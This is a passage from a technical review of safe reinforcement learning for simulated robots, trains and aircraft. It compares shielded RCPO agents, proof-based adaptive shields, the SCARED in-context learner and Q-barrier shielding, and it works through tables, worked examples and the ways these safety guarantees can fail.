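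The shielded agents also trained with a penalty on actions likely to bring high costs later. The table compares them with RCPO, the algorithm they build on, which already lowers the reward when an agent violates a safety limit. Each cell shows the return, then the cost rate, both averaged over the end of training.

| Task | RCPO with true values | Shield, 20 candidates | Shield, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
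| Point, goal | 16.4 / 2.50% | 14.7 / 1.96% | 14.4 / 2.34% |
| Point, button | 9.0 / 1.69% | 7.4 / 2.19% | 7.3 / 1.58% |
| Point, push | 0.12 / 0.63% | 0.03 / 0.90% | 0.31 / 0.53% |
| Point, circle | 30.8 / 2.47% | 26.8 / 1.81% | 28.2 / 1.87% |
| Car, goal | 15.6 / 2.23% | 15.7 / 2.51% | 13.2 / 2.65% |
| Car, button | 5.7 / 1.89% | 4.9 / 1.99% | 4.9 / 1.52% |
| Car, push | −0.09 / 0.60% | 0.04 / 0.61% | 0.00 / 0.50% |
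| Car, circle | 11.8 / 1.58% | 11.4 / 1.88% | 11.1 / 1.49% |

The cost rate was lower than RCPO's on seven of the eight tasks with 50 candidates, but on only two with 20. Many of the differences are within the variation between training runs. Kwon and colleagues found no consistent effect of the number of candidates, which they attribute to random sampling and large prediction errors. These figures therefore don't show that the shield reliably reduces violations during training. All the agents trained with a cost limit of zero, and none in the table reached it.

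Some of the benefit also came from the training penalty. With PPO-Lag, another base algorithm, the Point robot's cost rate on the circle task was 13.4%. The penalty alone reduced it to 2.2%, and with the shield added, it was between 2.0% and 4.3%, depending on the number of candidates. The shield seemed to help on the Car version, where the cost rate was 1.7% with the penalty alone and between 0.9% and 1.5% with both.

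The team then tested the trained policies for 100 episodes each with physical values 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, both outside the training range. All tasks except the circle also had extra obstacles. In Kwon and colleagues' plots, the shield and penalty together gave one of the better combinations of high return and low cost on every task. This is better evidence for the method than the training results, though it still comes from three training runs.

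The first check failed on 7% to 29% of steps, which triggered the rest of the procedure. The check only measures how close the robot is to danger, so the shield did not necessarily find that many unsafe actions. The computing time per episode rose by 5% to 45%.

Another experiment shows that even an agent that knows the task has to learn how to act safely under each set of conditions. Kwon and colleagues trained six algorithms twice, once with fixed physical values and once with values that changed between episodes. In the second case, they told the agents how the values had changed. For the Point robot, the combined return fell from 25.9 to 16.5 when the values varied, and the combined cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4.

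### Shields that come with a proof

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from a formal model instead of a learned one. An expert writes equations for the system, with bounds on the unknown quantities, and a rule for which actions are allowed. The expert then uses a theorem prover to prove that the rule keeps the system safe whenever the bounds are correct. During use, measurements tighten the bounds, so the rule allows more actions.

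One example is a train that must stop before a certain point. Its braking distance is v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b is its guaranteed deceleration. The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a train travels at 20 m/s and its true braking deceleration is 0.8 m/s². Each measurement of the deceleration has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². To keep the chance of overestimating the deceleration to one in a million, the shield must subtract 4.75 standard deviations from the measurement. A single reading of 0.8 m/s² then gives a lower bound of only 0.325 m/s², and a braking distance of 615 m. Averaging 25 readings makes the noise five times smaller, so an average of 0.8 m/s² raises the bound to 0.705 m/s² and reduces the distance to 284 m.

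The designer sets a total probability of failure, called the safety budget, and every new bound uses up part of it. The agent can learn when to combine measurements and how much of the budget to use on them. But it must decide without seeing the measured values, and it cannot reuse a measurement at a later step. Otherwise it could pick favourable readings and get bounds that are too optimistic.

If the real system fits the model and starts in a state the proof covers, it stays safe for the whole run with probability at least one minus the budget. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on the long-run cost rate because it includes the first step. The proof must also show that the shield always has a safe action, such as full braking, to use when it rejects the agent's choice.

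Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with three training runs per setting. The fixed shield in the table uses the same rule but never updates its bounds.

| Setting | Return without a shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
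| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash during training or testing, and the adaptive one recovered most or all of the return that the fixed one lost. Shielding added at most 15% to the running time. In the aircraft task, the other plane either follows the collision-avoidance rules or may do anything, and the agent has to infer which. Until the evidence shows that the plane is following the rules, the shield has to guard against any maneuver it could make.

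An agent can explore under such a shield, as the robot at the bridge did. It learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until it saw the bridge. With the fixed shield, it could never use what it saw to work out where it was safe to cross.

### Learning to stay within a budget

For many tasks, nobody can write an accurate formal model. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCARED, which learns safe adaptation from experience instead. A transformer takes as input the states, actions, rewards and costs from several episodes, along with how much cost it may still incur in the current episode.

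Training maximises

total expected return − λ · Σ max(0, expected cost of episode k − δ),

where the sum runs over the episodes of a task and δ is now a budget for each episode. The penalty weight λ rises for as long as the worst episode is over budget. Because an episode within its budget adds nothing to the penalty, a safe late episode cannot compensate for a dangerous first one.

However, the limit applies to the expected cost, so a budget of 5 would allow an agent to incur a cost of 50 in one run out of ten and nothing in the others. Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the policies at which their procedure would settle are the optimal ones within the budget. They do not fully prove that training reaches such a policy.

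One test used a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles, each carrying a penalty of 1 for stepping on it. Goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the test. The agent learns where the obstacles are by stepping on them, then avoids them in later episodes. This is acceptable if stepping on an obstacle causes only minor damage, but not if it could destroy the agent.

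In all five simulated environments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as its history grew. When Moeini and colleagues gave it a larger budget, it took more risks and got higher returns, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. A version of Algorithm Distillation trained on the learning histories of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm did worse. With a simulated four-legged robot, its cost rose and its return fell from episode to episode.

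### Checking actions against the remaining budget

SCARED's policy receives the remaining budget as an input, but it can still choose an action that is likely to exceed that budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield that checks each candidate action against the budget. Four networks each predict the total cost still to come after the action, and the shield uses the highest prediction, Q. The Q-barrier is B − Q, where B is the remaining budget, so it is negative when the action is likely to exceed the budget.

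The standard version of the shield makes such actions less likely instead of blocking them. It multiplies each candidate's weight by

exp(−max(0, Q − B)).

Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and two equally weighted actions have predicted costs of 2 and 5. The first action keeps its full weight and the second has its weight multiplied by e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the agent still chooses the second action 12% of the time.

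The table shows the average return and cost per episode over the whole adaptation period, for the three environments where Kwon and colleagues report both.

| Environment | SCARED | SCARED with Q-barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden obstacles | 0.62 / 1.66 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| Ant, unknown target speed | 248 / 1.34 | 324 / 0.34 |
| Half-cheetah, unknown target speed | 253 / 1.84 | 154 / 0.35 |

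On the half-cheetah, the shield reduced the cost but also reduced the return by 39%. Its predictions of the next state were least accurate there, which may have made it too cautious.

In the other two environments, Point and Car robots had to avoid hidden obstacles. With the shield, the cost was at first higher than SCARED's. It became lower from the third episode for Point and the second for Car, and from then on it averaged 25% lower for Point and 20% lower for Car. But in a separate test across many budgets, which included the early episodes, the reductions were only 2% and 1%. The unshielded policy might be safer for a robot that could not survive its first collision.

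### When the guarantees fail

Calibration can fail even if its average error rate is right. Suppose the lander has fired only its main engine for 100 steps. Its predictions were accurate, so conformal prediction sets a narrow margin. If the lander has wrongly inferred that its side engines are normal, it may then fire one close to the ground, where the prediction error is far larger than the margin and the craft crashes. The error rate is still within a 2% limit, because this is one miss in 101 steps. Selecting for high scores makes the problem worse, because a candidate may score well only because the model underestimates its danger.

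A shield offers less protection if it relies on the same wrong inference as the policy. In the adaptive shield, the policy and the safety predictions use the same coefficients, and in the Q-barrier method they use the same encoder. If that encoder represents swapped engines as normal, the policy selects the wrong burst and the shield may allow it. The adaptive shield can widen its margin after observing large errors. The Q-barrier's four cost networks guard against an error in one of them, but all four receive the same encoding and could be wrong in the same way.

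Kwon and colleagues checked whether the Q-barrier's prediction for each action was at least the immediate cost plus the predicted cost from the next state. This held for about 70% to 90% of steps, depending on the environment. The shield also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with the predicted cost, so it can approve an action whose predicted cost exceeds the actual remaining budget. Their theorem bounds how far the safety margin can fall in one step but does not guarantee that the agent stays within its budget.

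One way to protect against a shared mistake would be to allow only actions that are safe in every task the agent cannot rule out. Near the ground, this rule would block a side burst unless the agent had strong evidence about its engines. But if the craft were already tipping over, the rule might block every action that could save it.

When no safe action is available, the adaptive shield takes the action with the best score. So does a stricter version of the Q-barrier, which normally blocks actions over budget. This stricter version isn't always safer. On the half-cheetah, it had a higher cost than the standard version, perhaps because small prediction errors can move an action across the limit.

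It is better to avoid such situations, which requires looking ahead. The adaptive shield usually predicts only one or two steps, because errors build up over longer predictions. For a train that needs 284 m to stop, a check that short would not detect the danger until it was too late to brake. Feng and colleagues' rule includes the whole braking distance, so it intervenes in time.

That protection depends on the expert's model. If the model lets the power of the lander's engines vary but assumes that "left" always fires the left engine, the proof does not apply to a lander with swapped engines. More measurements would not help, just as they would not help an agent whose list is missing the task.

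None of these results comes from hardware. In simulation, a robot that collides during its first 100 steps can carry on and calibrate its shield, and a SCARED agent can use the collision to do better in the next episode. A physical robot may be unable to continue after a collision.
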